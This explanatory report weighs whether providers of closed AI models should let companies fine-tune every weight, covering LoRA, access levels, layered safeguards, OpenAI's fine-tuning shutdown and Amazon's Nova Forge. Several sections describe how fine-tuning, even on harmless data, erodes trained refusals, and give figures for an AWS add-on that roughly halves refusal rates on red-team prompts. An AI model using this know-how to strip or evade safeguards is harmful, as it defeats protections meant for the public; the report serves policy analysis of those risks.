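# Full-parameter fine-tuning of closed frontier models by outside companies: the safety questions for providers

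## What full-parameter access to a closed model means

A large language model produces text using billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and train further. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. A company that builds a product on a closed model, called an application builder, often wants a model that differs from the standard version, such as one that knows its private codebase or reasons well about drug chemistry. A common way to get one is fine-tuning, which is further training on the builder's own material. Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight. Most commercial services for closed models allow much less than this.

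Before allowing full-parameter access, the provider (the company that trained the model) has to decide what the customer may change and what the provider will still be able to see afterwards. These are separate decisions. A provider can let a customer change every weight and still monitor every request the new model receives, as long as the model stays on the provider's machines. If it hands the model over instead, it may see nothing of what happens next, even if the model is unaltered.

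### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) describes the result as linguistic fluency and broad world knowledge. Post-training comes last and adapts the model to tasks and users, mostly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers to prompts. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as the provider intends, is part of post-training.

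Mid-training comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition. In practice it means a phase shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a mixture of general text and more specialised material such as code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long documents among the abilities it improves.

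Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. A base model is a checkpoint from before post-training. It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as a web page might. Developers have not yet trained it to follow instructions reliably, refuse requests, or respond in a particular manner, but it may have learned whatever the pretraining text contained about dangerous subjects. Mid-training data often includes instruction-formatted text, so a checkpoint from just after that stage may answer questions fairly well before developers have trained it to refuse any.

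Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, documents the training sequence for its Nova models more openly than most. *Supervised Fine-Tuning* lists four stages: pretraining at a constant learning rate (how far each batch of data moves the weights), training as that rate decreases, training on longer texts, and finally instruction-following and safety training. It also states that the early checkpoints have had no safety training.

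A customer would want an unfinished model mainly because it learns new material more readily. AWS points customers with more than 100 billion tokens of raw text towards the checkpoint from the end of the constant-rate stage, whereas a thousand or so worked examples are enough to begin supervised fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers some independent support for the idea that timing matters. It argues that a model takes better to later fine-tuning if its developer never ramped down the learning rate.

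### Every weight, or a small add-on

Full-parameter fine-tuning starts from the provider's weights and adjusts all of them, batch by batch, towards values that make the customer's data more probable. The total change contains as many numbers as the model itself. Most of the weights are in large matrices, and a matrix of 8,192 rows by 8,192 columns, a plausible size for a big model, has 67,108,864 trainable weights.

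Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves that matrix alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original matrix W and learning a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with

W + BA

in place of W. For the matrix above, with a rank of 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. The trainable numbers come to 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144, or about 0.39% of the original. A rank of 16 is realistic: Google Cloud offers adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an adapter being the add-on that such training produces.

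Because its rank is 16, the correction BA can change the output in at most 16 independent directions out of 8,192, whatever the input. This limit usually does little harm. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is low in rank, and on GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins. After training, an engineer can add BA into W, which keeps the matrix the same size and speed as before, and can subtract it again to recover the original.

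LoRA reduces memory and storage much more than computation. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each customised model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Because LoRA models can all share one frozen original, a hundred of them would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with about 35 terabytes for full copies. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* puts LoRA's compute at roughly 67% of that of full fine-tuning.

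For a provider with thousands of customers, what probably matters most is the serving. One server can hold the frozen model in memory alongside many adapters and, as Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* explains, answer requests for all of them in the same batch. A fully retrained model shares no weights with its neighbours. It needs its own copy on its own chips, busy or idle. (The saving does not always reach the customer's bill. Microsoft fine-tunes OpenAI's models with LoRA on its cloud and, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, still charges by the hour for each deployed model, whether or not anyone calls it.)

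Recent research suggests that customers lose less by using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning than earlier results indicated. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper, compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 prompt-and-answer pairs in one setting and about 20 billion tokens of raw text in the other. At the usual low ranks, LoRA did substantially worse, though it kept more of the model's other abilities. Thinking Machines Lab later got better results from LoRA by attaching the add-on to all of the model's layers and tuning the learning rate separately for each method. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. LoRA then matched full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction and reasoning datasets, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1.

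The laboratory explains the reinforcement learning result by comparing how much information training provides with how much the add-on can store. If each scored attempt provides about one bit of information, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide about 320,000 bits, and even a rank-1 add-on to a model with eight billion weights has three million numbers in which to store them. The experiments used open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, so applying the result to the largest closed models is an inference.

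Nobody seems to dispute that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning on very large datasets. AWS's *FFT*, a guide to full fine-tuning, recommends changing all the weights for big shifts of domain with plenty of good data, and warns that small datasets risk making the model forget what it knew. The technical case for full-parameter training is therefore strongest for customers with a great deal of text, who also have reason to ask for an early checkpoint. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different internal structure, even when the resulting models score equally.

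### Levels of access

Providers can offer several levels of access between selling a model's answers and handing over the model itself. The table lists these levels in order and shows which party controls each part of the arrangement.

| Level of access | Training data | Training objective | Weights | Running model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No customer training | Provider | Provider | Provider |
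| Hosted LoRA on curated examples | Customer, subject to provider's screening | Provider | Provider holds the model and stores the add-on | Provider |
| Hosted reinforcement learning with the customer's scoring | Customer supplies prompts | Customer writes the scoring, provider the algorithm | Provider holds the model and stores the add-on | Provider |
| Hosted full-parameter training from a finished model | Customer | Shared; varies by service | Provider stores a separate full copy | Provider's machines, with some settings left to the customer |
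| Hosted full-parameter training from a base model | Customer, sometimes mixed with provider's data | Shared; varies by service | Provider stores a separate full copy | Provider's machines, with some settings left to the customer |
| Weight transfer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Prompting means writing instructions and examples into each request. Most outsiders, including researchers, use closed models this way. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed 137 papers that used closed models and found almost no other kind of use.

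Hosted LoRA on curated examples is the ordinary fine-tuning service. The customer uploads a file of prompts with the answers it wants, and the provider trains an add-on and runs the result. Microsoft requires at least ten examples and advises using hundreds or thousands. The provider can inspect the file. When Microsoft opened GPT-4 to fine-tuning, it screened the training data for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content, failed any job above a severity threshold, and tested the finished model for harmful responses before the customer could deploy it. OpenAI is closing its own self-serve version. According to its timetable, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and the remaining active customers can start no new jobs from January 6, 2027.

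Reinforcement learning with the customer's own scoring gives the customer control over part of the training objective. Google Cloud's service for Gemini has the model generate several answers to each prompt, scores them from −1 to 1 with as many as 16 weighted scoring functions, and updates a LoRA add-on to raise the score. One option sends the answers to a web address where the customer's own code scores them. The customer has no more access to the weights than with curated examples, but the host has less to inspect. There is no file of desired answers to screen, and if the scoring code is private, the host sees the scores but not how they were calculated. The host also sees the answers the model generated during training, which may well be better evidence of the customer's intentions.

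With hosted full-parameter training, the customer directs a run that may change every weight in a copy of the model. How much of the training objective the customer controls depends on the service. Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, is among the most permissive. It lets selected customers write their own code for data preparation, scoring and the loss function (the quantity that training minimises), while Fireworks runs the training and keeps the checkpoints. The public example among closed models is Amazon's Nova Forge, on sale since December 2025 according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025).

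It is unclear who holds the resulting weights. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs*, the trained checkpoint is kept in storage that the service manages, but AWS promises on its sales page that custom models "stay in your own AWS account". Most likely, the customer decides who may use the model but cannot take it out of AWS. For fully retrained Nova models, AWS lets customers choose the machine type, scaling rules and context length (how much text the model can take in at once) for the running copy.

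These arrangements stay the same if the customer starts from a base model, but the fine-tuning then has to teach the model to follow instructions and when to refuse, which a finished model has already learned. The data for this has to come from the customer or from the provider, which can mix its own data into the run.

In a weight transfer, the customer receives the weights and runs them in its own data centre. Apple's agreement with Google over Gemini is the nearest commercial example. Miller and colleagues observe that no outside organisation can limit or oversee the use of downloaded open weights unless the user chooses to run them on someone else's machines. The same is true of closed weights in a customer's data centre, except that the provider knows who the customer is and has a contract to enforce.

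Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that the smaller one performs similarly. Microsoft gives the example of collecting answers from OpenAI's o1 model and using them to fine-tune the cheaper GPT-4o mini. This requires only prompting the larger model, not access to its weights. The provider can still monitor the smaller model if both models are its own, but not if the smaller one is an open-weight model running on the customer's hardware.

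### Three layers of safeguards

OpenAI (2025) lists its measures against misuse as refusals, data redaction, usage policies, usage monitoring, enforcement, alerts to partners and restricting access to the models themselves to trusted users. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities, so the details may change. But these kinds of measures are common across the industry, and they are applied in three places.

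Some safeguards are behaviour trained into the weights, chiefly refusals. Others depend on the provider running the service: classifiers (separate programs that check requests and answers for harmful content), logs that let staff investigate later, screening of training data, and tests before deployment. The rest apply to the customer, whom the provider can vet beforehand and bind by contract. The International AI Safety Report (2025) instead sorts safeguards by whether they act in training, in deployment or in monitoring afterwards, and calls the combination defence-in-depth, meaning that when one fails, another may catch the problem. Sorting them by where they sit makes it easier to see which ones a given form of access removes.

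Prompting removes nothing. A user may talk the model into a bad answer, but the safety training is intact for the next request.

Every form of fine-tuning, including LoRA, can change the behaviour trained into a model. In LoRA, the frozen matrices still contain the provider's safety training, but the model's answers come from W + BA, and the added term BA can counteract the frozen W. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) point out in *SafeTuneBed* that providers align a model once, let the customer train on top, and do not repeat the expensive alignment afterwards. Providers are in effect assuming that refusals will survive, but experiments have found that even well-meant training data can weaken them. Full-parameter training from a finished model relies on the same assumption, with every weight free to change. The assumption does not apply to training from a base model, which has no trained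 refusals to preserve.

Classifiers and logs stay in place by default at every hosted level, because they are separate from the model and retraining does not alter them. However, a provider can agree to loosen them. AWS moderates the output of Nova models by default, but it can switch off some categories of moderation for approved customers, although fixed controls for child protection and privacy remain. AWS also recommends that these customers start from a checkpoint without safety training. With both trained safeguards and moderation reduced, safety depends much more on how well AWS chose the customer.

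Hosting a model does not guarantee that the provider looks at the customer's data. In an older white paper, Google Cloud promised customers that it would not log their prompts and training data, or use them to improve its models, without permission. Business customers want such promises, so a provider's agreements with them partly determine what it can see.

When a provider transfers a model's weights, it also loses control over the classifiers and logs used to monitor the model. The recipient may run its own, and these may work well. The provider can then rely only on its choice of partner, the contract, and whatever inspection rights it negotiated.

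### Two separate choices

The choice of starting checkpoint is separate from the choice of which weights to train, though people often use "full-parameter access" to mean both an early checkpoint and every weight open to change. In AWS's recipes, one line of the configuration file sets the starting checkpoint and another turns LoRA on. An early or a later checkpoint can be trained either in full or with LoRA. Thinking Machines Lab, for instance, trained LoRA add-ons on a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, in its experiments on mathematics problems.

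The number of trainable weights determines how much new material the model can absorb and how much it costs to store and serve, while the starting checkpoint determines whether the model has any safety training when fine-tuning begins. A LoRA add-on to a base model trains far fewer weights than the model contains, but the base model has not been trained to refuse, so any refusals have to come from the fine-tuning data. Full-parameter training from a finished model can change every weight, but it starts with the provider's safety training in place. A provider that offered base checkpoints with LoRA only, as a cautious option, would give up the refusals and still withhold the capacity to learn from large datasets, which is the main reason to want an early checkpoint.

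## The case for withholding full-parameter access

A provider can refuse all of these arrangements and sell only the finished model's answers. The first reason to refuse is that safety test results apply only to the weights that were tested. Before release, a provider tries to establish how much its model could help someone plan a cyberattack, how reliably it refuses harmful requests, and how it behaves when it works unsupervised for hours. Once a customer has changed the weights, the provider is running a model it has not tested and can no longer vouch for its behaviour.

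The provider could also test the new model, but there may be too many models to test each one thoroughly. OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 to self-serve fine-tuning in August 2023. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). A provider can run an automated check on each model at that scale, as Microsoft does, but not weeks of expert testing. Full-parameter fine-tuning would have far fewer customers because of the data and hardware it requires, so this objection to it is weaker.

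A fine-tunable model is also only as safe as the worst variant its provider lets customers make, because allowing fine-tuning amounts to releasing every such variant. Someone who wants a harmful one has to succeed only once. If 1,000 customers each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of producing a dangerous model, on purpose or by accident, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The amount of harm that follows depends on where the model runs, since a provider that notices the problem can switch off a model on its own servers.

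Research in 2025 found that customers could use leading providers' moderated fine-tuning services to strip a model's safeguards. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found in tests on open-weight models that even entirely harmless training examples can weaken a model's safety training, so a customer can cause this damage without bad intent. It also found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely stop attacks from another. Results varied a lot between models, and some attacks that worked on older models had less effect on newer ones, so the tests do not give a failure rate for a current closed model.

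This argument also applies to LoRA. A provider that sells LoRA but refuses full-parameter training needs another reason, for example that full-parameter training can teach a model more, or that customers often want to start full-parameter training from a checkpoint with no refusals. Refusing all customer training is more consistent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both come close to doing so, although OpenAI gave different reasons.

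### OpenAI's withdrawal from customer training

OpenAI used to offer much more extensive customisation. In November 2023 it announced a Custom Models programme, in which its researchers would train a version of GPT-4 for a selected organisation. OpenAI said they would modify every step of training, from extra pretraining on the customer's subject to a tailored round of reinforcement learning. The customer had to supply a minimum of billions of tokens of its own data and had exclusive use of the resulting model.

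In April 2024 OpenAI added assisted fine-tuning, a lighter option than full custom training. It used LoRA-like methods at a larger scale than the self-serve platform allowed. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, spent several weeks with OpenAI adapting GPT-4 to customer service in Korean. OpenAI reported that the quality of conversation summaries rose by 35% and accuracy at recognising what callers wanted rose by 33%. The showcase for full custom training was a case-law model for Harvey, a legal software company. OpenAI's staff did the training, so Harvey got a deeply retrained model without controlling the training run or holding an early checkpoint.

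Most customers used the self-serve platform, which grew to cover GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, a small reasoning model. When o4-mini became available for fine-tuning, VentureBeat cautioned businesses that fine-tuned models may be easier to jailbreak, which means using prompts to get around a model's restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, o4-mini was the only model customers could train by reinforcement learning.

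The GPT-5 family was never on the public list. A few customers could fine-tune GPT-5 through Microsoft, whose *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed it in May 2026 as a private preview that many subscribers could not use. The version in that preview dates from August 2025, and OpenAI is retiring it from its own service on December 11, 2026.

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was winding the platform down. The table lists the stages of the closure and the dates when tuned models stop working, according to OpenAI and its *Deprecations* page.

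| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never run fine-tuning can no longer begin |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can start no new jobs |
| October 23, 2026 | Shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, and of the older babbage-002 and davinci-002 |
| January 6, 2027 | Remaining customers can start no new jobs |
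| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with every tuned version of them |

OpenAI promised in May that fine-tuned models would keep running until it retired their base models. In October it set a retirement date for the main base models that falls eight days after the last training jobs, so a company that trains a model at the last opportunity can use it for little more than a week. OpenAI suggests moving to GPT-6 Luna, a newer model that isn't available on its fine-tuning platform. It also says developers may in some cases be able to buy dedicated capacity through its sales team to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

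OpenAI's notices cover the self-serve platform and do not mention the Custom Models programme, so it is unclear whether the programme survives. The 2024 announcement now has a banner about the platform's closure, but its description of the bespoke service is unchanged. A large enough customer may still be able to buy a custom model.

### Stated reasons and commercial ones

In April 2024 OpenAI expected that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have customised models, but two years later it told developers that they mostly did not need them. In an email quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Neither the quoted passages nor OpenAI's public notices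 mention safety, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI considers fine-tuning too dangerous.

Customers on OpenAI's developer forum suspected other motives. One wondered whether the company was saving money (*OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*), and another thought it was short of chips (*OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*). These are guesses, but cost is a plausible factor. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, argues that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users compared with better prompts and tools.

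OpenAI's explanation fits small customers better than large ones. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI, also said that most engineers have moved on from training, but that a small elite, including the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, is doing more of it than ever. Those companies are the most likely to want full-parameter fine-tuning. Falling demand for self-serve tuning is a good reason to close a self-serve platform, but it does not explain why a provider would turn those companies away.

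Competition may give providers a reason to withhold full-parameter access. Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly sell their own applications, which puts them in competition with companies that build on their models. *Will Anthropic and OpenAI Stop Selling Companies Their Most Advanced AI Technology?* (Long Yue, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, gives the design company Canva as a recent example. Some investors have warned developers that Anthropic may keep its best technology for its own products. A provider with that plan would probably not want to help a rival build a better specialised model from its weights. But both companies have strong reasons not to cut developers off. Selling model access to developers brings both companies billions of dollars, and a market leader that cut off its competitors could expect an antitrust investigation.

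Providers also want to stop others from copying their models. Long Yue lists distillation among the pressures towards tighter access, and cites a former Anthropic researcher who considers it basically impossible to prevent altogether. The risk of copying is a good reason not to hand over weights, since anyone who has them has a copy of the model. It is a weaker reason to refuse training on the provider's own servers, because the weights stay there and a copier can already collect answers to train on from the standard model.

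The cost objection applies most directly to full-parameter training, because each customer's model needs its own chips. But a provider can charge for those chips instead of withholding the service, and a customer with billions of tokens of proprietary data may accept the price.

Safety and commercial interest can also favor the same decision, which makes a provider's motives hard to judge from outside. Anthropic deliberately weakened its Fable model at cybersecurity tasks, according to Long Yue, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to accept such limits when it uses its models in its own applications. Anthropic's concern about distillation is also partly about safety. In an August 2026 risk report, the company warned that a copy may inherit a model's dangerous abilities without adequate protection against misuse.

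### Where Anthropic and Google stand

Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its own service. The *Glossary* in its Claude documentation tells interested customers to ask their Anthropic contact, so private arrangements may exist.

For a while, there was one public way to fine-tune a Claude model, through Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced that customers could tune Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed no other Claude model, and customers could train Haiku only in AWS's Oregon region.

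By then the listing was out of date. AWS accepts no new fine-tuning jobs for models marked Legacy, and Claude 3 Haiku became Legacy in Oregon on March 10, 2026, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. The model stopped working there on September 10, according to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, and in the last regions in November. In May, Sawers had still named Claude on Bedrock as an option for companies leaving OpenAI. There now appears to be no public way to fine-tune any Claude model.

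Google still lets customers tune Gemini, as Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains, but it has been slow to offer tuning for its newest models. In June 2026 a customer posting as Dev_Team1, in *Allowlist request*, asked Google for permission to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a real-time interview product. The customer had gone as far as they could with prompting, saw only the 2.5 models offered for tuning, and understood that access to 3.1 was restricted. Google may have made more models tunable since, and it is unclear whether customers can tune Gemini 4, the current generation.

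Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for November 2026 describe a more permissive Gemini 4 Neon for defensive cybersecurity, available to customers Google has approved. A variant like this is probably the best option that a provider refusing full-parameter access can offer customers with a legitimate need for fewer restrictions. The provider makes the variant, can test it once, and chooses who uses it. But such a variant doesn't help a company that wants the model to learn its private data.

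### Customers who go elsewhere

The main objection to refusal is that customers who need a modified model will get one elsewhere. Harvey and Cursor have both begun training their own models to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI. Smaller companies face the same choice. Austin's *Request*, a forum post, asks Google to open Gemini 3.1 to tuning. One developer replied that they ran tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro models for a Korean document-editing service. Google had scheduled that model for retirement, and without a newer Gemini to tune, the developer expected a "painful process" of moving to different platforms and models.

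A customer that cannot retrain all of Gemini can retrain an open-weight model instead. Google's own cloud offers full fine-tuning of models such as Llama 3.1, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. The customer could also retrain Llama on its own machines, where none of the closed provider's safeguards would apply. If the customer is careless rather than malicious, refusing it full-parameter access to the closed model may well make matters worse.

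Defenders of refusal can reply that a provider is responsible first for its own model. It built the model, profits from it, and will take the blame if a customer turns it into something dangerous. Governments have started to act on this basis. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that the US government had ordered Anthropic to shut down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a reported jailbreak. The government was also approving customers one by one for the preview of a new OpenAI model. A provider in that position would find it hard to justify letting those customers change the model's weights, regardless of what they could do with Llama.

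The reply is persuasive about what a provider owes its regulators and the public, but less so about total harm, because a refused customer may do the same damage with another model. Refusal prevents harm only where the closed model can do something dangerous that the available alternatives cannot, so the value of refusing depends on how far ahead the closed model is.

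## The case for offering it on the provider's own servers

A provider that does not want to lose these customers can retrain its closed model for them on its own machines and keep the weights. The customer never receives the weights, so it cannot leak them or remove the classifiers around the model. The provider can block the account if it finds misuse, and if it later finds a flaw in its classifiers, it can fix them for every custom model at once.

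A provider that keeps the weights can limit how long a dangerous variant runs by blocking the customer's account, but it cannot undo what the model has already produced. Someone who wanted a single piece of malware may have it within an hour, and a customer who collects enough of the model's answers can train a copy on them. Keeping the weights is therefore a good defence against misuse that needs continual access, such as large-scale fraud, but a weak one when a single use is enough.

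Amazon Nova Forge is the clearest public example of such a service. AWS chief executive Matt Garman said in Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) that customers kept telling him they wanted a frontier model "that actually just understands my data". Its first customers included Booking.com, Sony and Reddit.

### How Nova Forge works

An organisation requests access through AWS's console and waits for Amazon's Nova team to approve the request, according to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*. The organisation then chooses a starting checkpoint from one of the points in training shown in the table.

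| Checkpoint saved after | Nova 1 Micro, Lite and Pro | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at a constant learning rate | Yes | No |
| Training as the learning rate falls | No | Yes |
| Training on longer texts | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction and safety training | Yes | Yes |

The gap in the first row weakens part of AWS's sales pitch. In a talk transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, AWS product manager Karan Bhandarkar argued that Forge's early checkpoint learns new material better than an open-weight base model, because developers release base models after the learning rate has dropped. Nova 2 Lite's earliest checkpoint also comes after the drop, so only the older Nova 1 models seem to have this advantage.

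Next, the customer decides how much of Amazon's own training data to mix with its own. Mixing is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Training on the customer's data alone favours any change to the weights that improves the customer's task, including changes that damage abilities the data never exercises. If a quarter of the examples come from Amazon, the run instead minimises, on average,

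0.75 × L(customer) + 0.25 × L(Amazon)

where L is the model's average error on each set of examples. A change that ruins general reasoning raises the second term, so training tends to avoid it.

AWS's *Nova Forge SDK series part 2* describes a test of this by an AWS team in China, on a customer-feedback task with 1,420 categories. AWS News' *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026) gives the results for Nova 2 Lite. Full-parameter training on customer data alone raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding the right cases and avoiding false alarms, by 17 points, from 0.387 to about 0.554. But the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 0.75 to 0.47. With 25% Amazon data, MMLU accuracy fell only to 0.74, while F1 rose by 12 points, about five fewer than with customer data alone.

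That is a good result for mixing, but MMLU contains no requests that a model should refuse. AWS also promises, in *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*, that mixing helps preserve "safety benefits", and Amazon's data includes a category of examples about safety and responsible use. In AWS's sample recipes, half of the examples come from Amazon. Safety examples make up 1% of that half for Nova 1 and 1.5% for Nova 2 Lite, or 0.5% and 0.75% of all examples. Customers can change these shares or leave Amazon's data out. AWS advises customers who care only about their own task to start from the finished model and skip mixing.

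The customer also chooses between LoRA and full-parameter training. AWS's *Amazon Nova recipes* lists both for supervised fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning on Nova 2 Lite. Full supervised fine-tuning is among the standard recipes, so a customer apparently doesn't need a Forge subscription to retrain every weight of a finished Nova model. The subscription adds the early checkpoints, Amazon's data, and the option of reinforcement learning with scoring in the customer's own systems.

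With that last option, AWS sends each of the model's answers to the customer's system, which returns a score. Bhandarkar gave the example of a drug-discovery laboratory, which may judge a proposed molecule with simulations and chemistry software that it could never reduce to a small scoring script. For tasks with many steps, the customer can also run the whole sequence and decide what happens after each of the model's actions. Cosine AI, a London start-up that helped design this feature, trains its coding model with the same tools the model uses in production.

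The finished model can run in two places, both on Amazon's cloud. A customer can import it into Bedrock as a private model or run it on SageMaker Inference, renting specific machines by the hour. AWS's *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models* lists fully retrained versions of Nova Micro, Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite as eligible for SageMaker Inference.

Forge costs $100,000 a year, not including computing or help from Amazon's engineers, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio. The computing can be substantial, since AWS asks for at least four of its large GPU servers to train a Lite model and six for Nova Pro. Amazon compares the price with the hundreds of millions of dollars a company might spend building a model from scratch.

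At launch, Amazon promised subscribers early access to two stronger models, Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reported that Amazon was phasing out Omni and other models but keeping Nova 2 Lite and Forge. By August, Nova 2 Lite was the only second-generation model AWS listed for customisation.

### Whether the weights can leave AWS

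AWS promises in *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* that "every model you build stays yours". But AWS manages both the storage bucket that holds the trained Nova checkpoints and the keys that encrypt them. Customers also cannot log in to the main training machine, a restriction that AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* attributes to security controls.

AWS explicitly bans export only for models that customers train by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. It delivers these as *Restricted Model Packages*, which "cannot be downloaded, exported, or viewed directly". For other training jobs, the customer receives the checkpoint's storage location, which it can use to test or deploy the model. The sample code in AWS's announcement of SageMaker Inference loads a custom Nova model from a bucket labelled as the customer's own. That is hard to reconcile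 with the rest, though the label may be only a placeholder. AWS seems to document no way to download Nova weights, so customers most likely cannot export them, but a customer or regulator who wanted certainty would need it written into the contract.

### Which safeguards a customer can relax

Forge includes what AWS calls a Responsible AI Toolkit, made up of the safety examples in Amazon's training data, tests of how well a custom model detects and rejects harmful content, and runtime controls that moderate the model's answers. The tests are for the customer, whom AWS makes responsible for testing its application and deciding whether the results are good enough. Bedrock validates a custom model before importing it, according to AWS's *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model*, but it probably checks that the files work, not how the model behaves.

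The runtime controls matter most for a customer who starts from an early checkpoint, because that model has no trained refusals. AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings* describes two main safeguards on a standard Nova model: its own training, and a separate "output model" that checks its answers. Approved customers can have both relaxed in four areas:

- safety, which covers dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances
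- sensitive content, such as profanity, nudity and bullying
- fairness, which covers bias and cultural considerations
- security, which covers malware and other malicious content

AWS lets customers loosen the security controls alone, the other three categories together, or all four. A cybersecurity firm can keep the limits on weapons and drugs, but a film studio that only wants its model to handle profanity has to accept looser rules on weapons and drugs too. Separate settings would be safer, and it isn't obvious why AWS bundles them. The controls that protect children and personal privacy stay on in every combination.

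In *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), AWS describes eligible customers only as having "approved business use cases" and tells anyone interested to contact their account manager. For Forge customers, the settings are available on Nova 1 Lite and Pro, through Bedrock in AWS's Virginia region. AWS approves Forge access and relaxed moderation separately. A Forge subscriber without approval for relaxed moderation can still train a model that never refuses, but AWS's runtime controls will continue to moderate its answers by default.

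AWS makes the change to the model itself by training a LoRA add-on that reduces refusals in the approved areas. It shares the add-on with the customer's account and adjusts the output checks to match. In *Teaching models to forget*, AWS tested such an add-on on Nova 2 Lite and reported the share of prompts each version refused.

| Type of prompt | Standard model refused | Customised model refused |
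|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts | 98.1% | 47.0% |
| Security | 91.6% | 45.7% |
| Safety | 86.5% | 32.8% |
| Sensitive content | 79.0% | 33.6% |
| Fairness | 51.8% | 23.8% |

The customised model lost less than two percentage points on tests of instruction following, mathematics and coding. AWS presents the lower figures as useful requests that the standard model was blocking, which the settings are meant to allow for legitimate customers. But testers write red-team prompts to draw out harmful answers, so some of that fall is probably lost protection. The add-on would be just as useful to a malicious customer, so the quality of AWS's approval process matters more than anything in the table. AWS's tests did not cover the fixed controls on child safety and privacy.

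### Reddit's moderation model

Content moderation looks like an obvious reason for a legitimate customer to want fewer refusals. A moderation model has to process threats, slurs and descriptions of violence, and a model trained to decline such material might refuse to classify it. Reddit is the best-known Forge customer with this problem.

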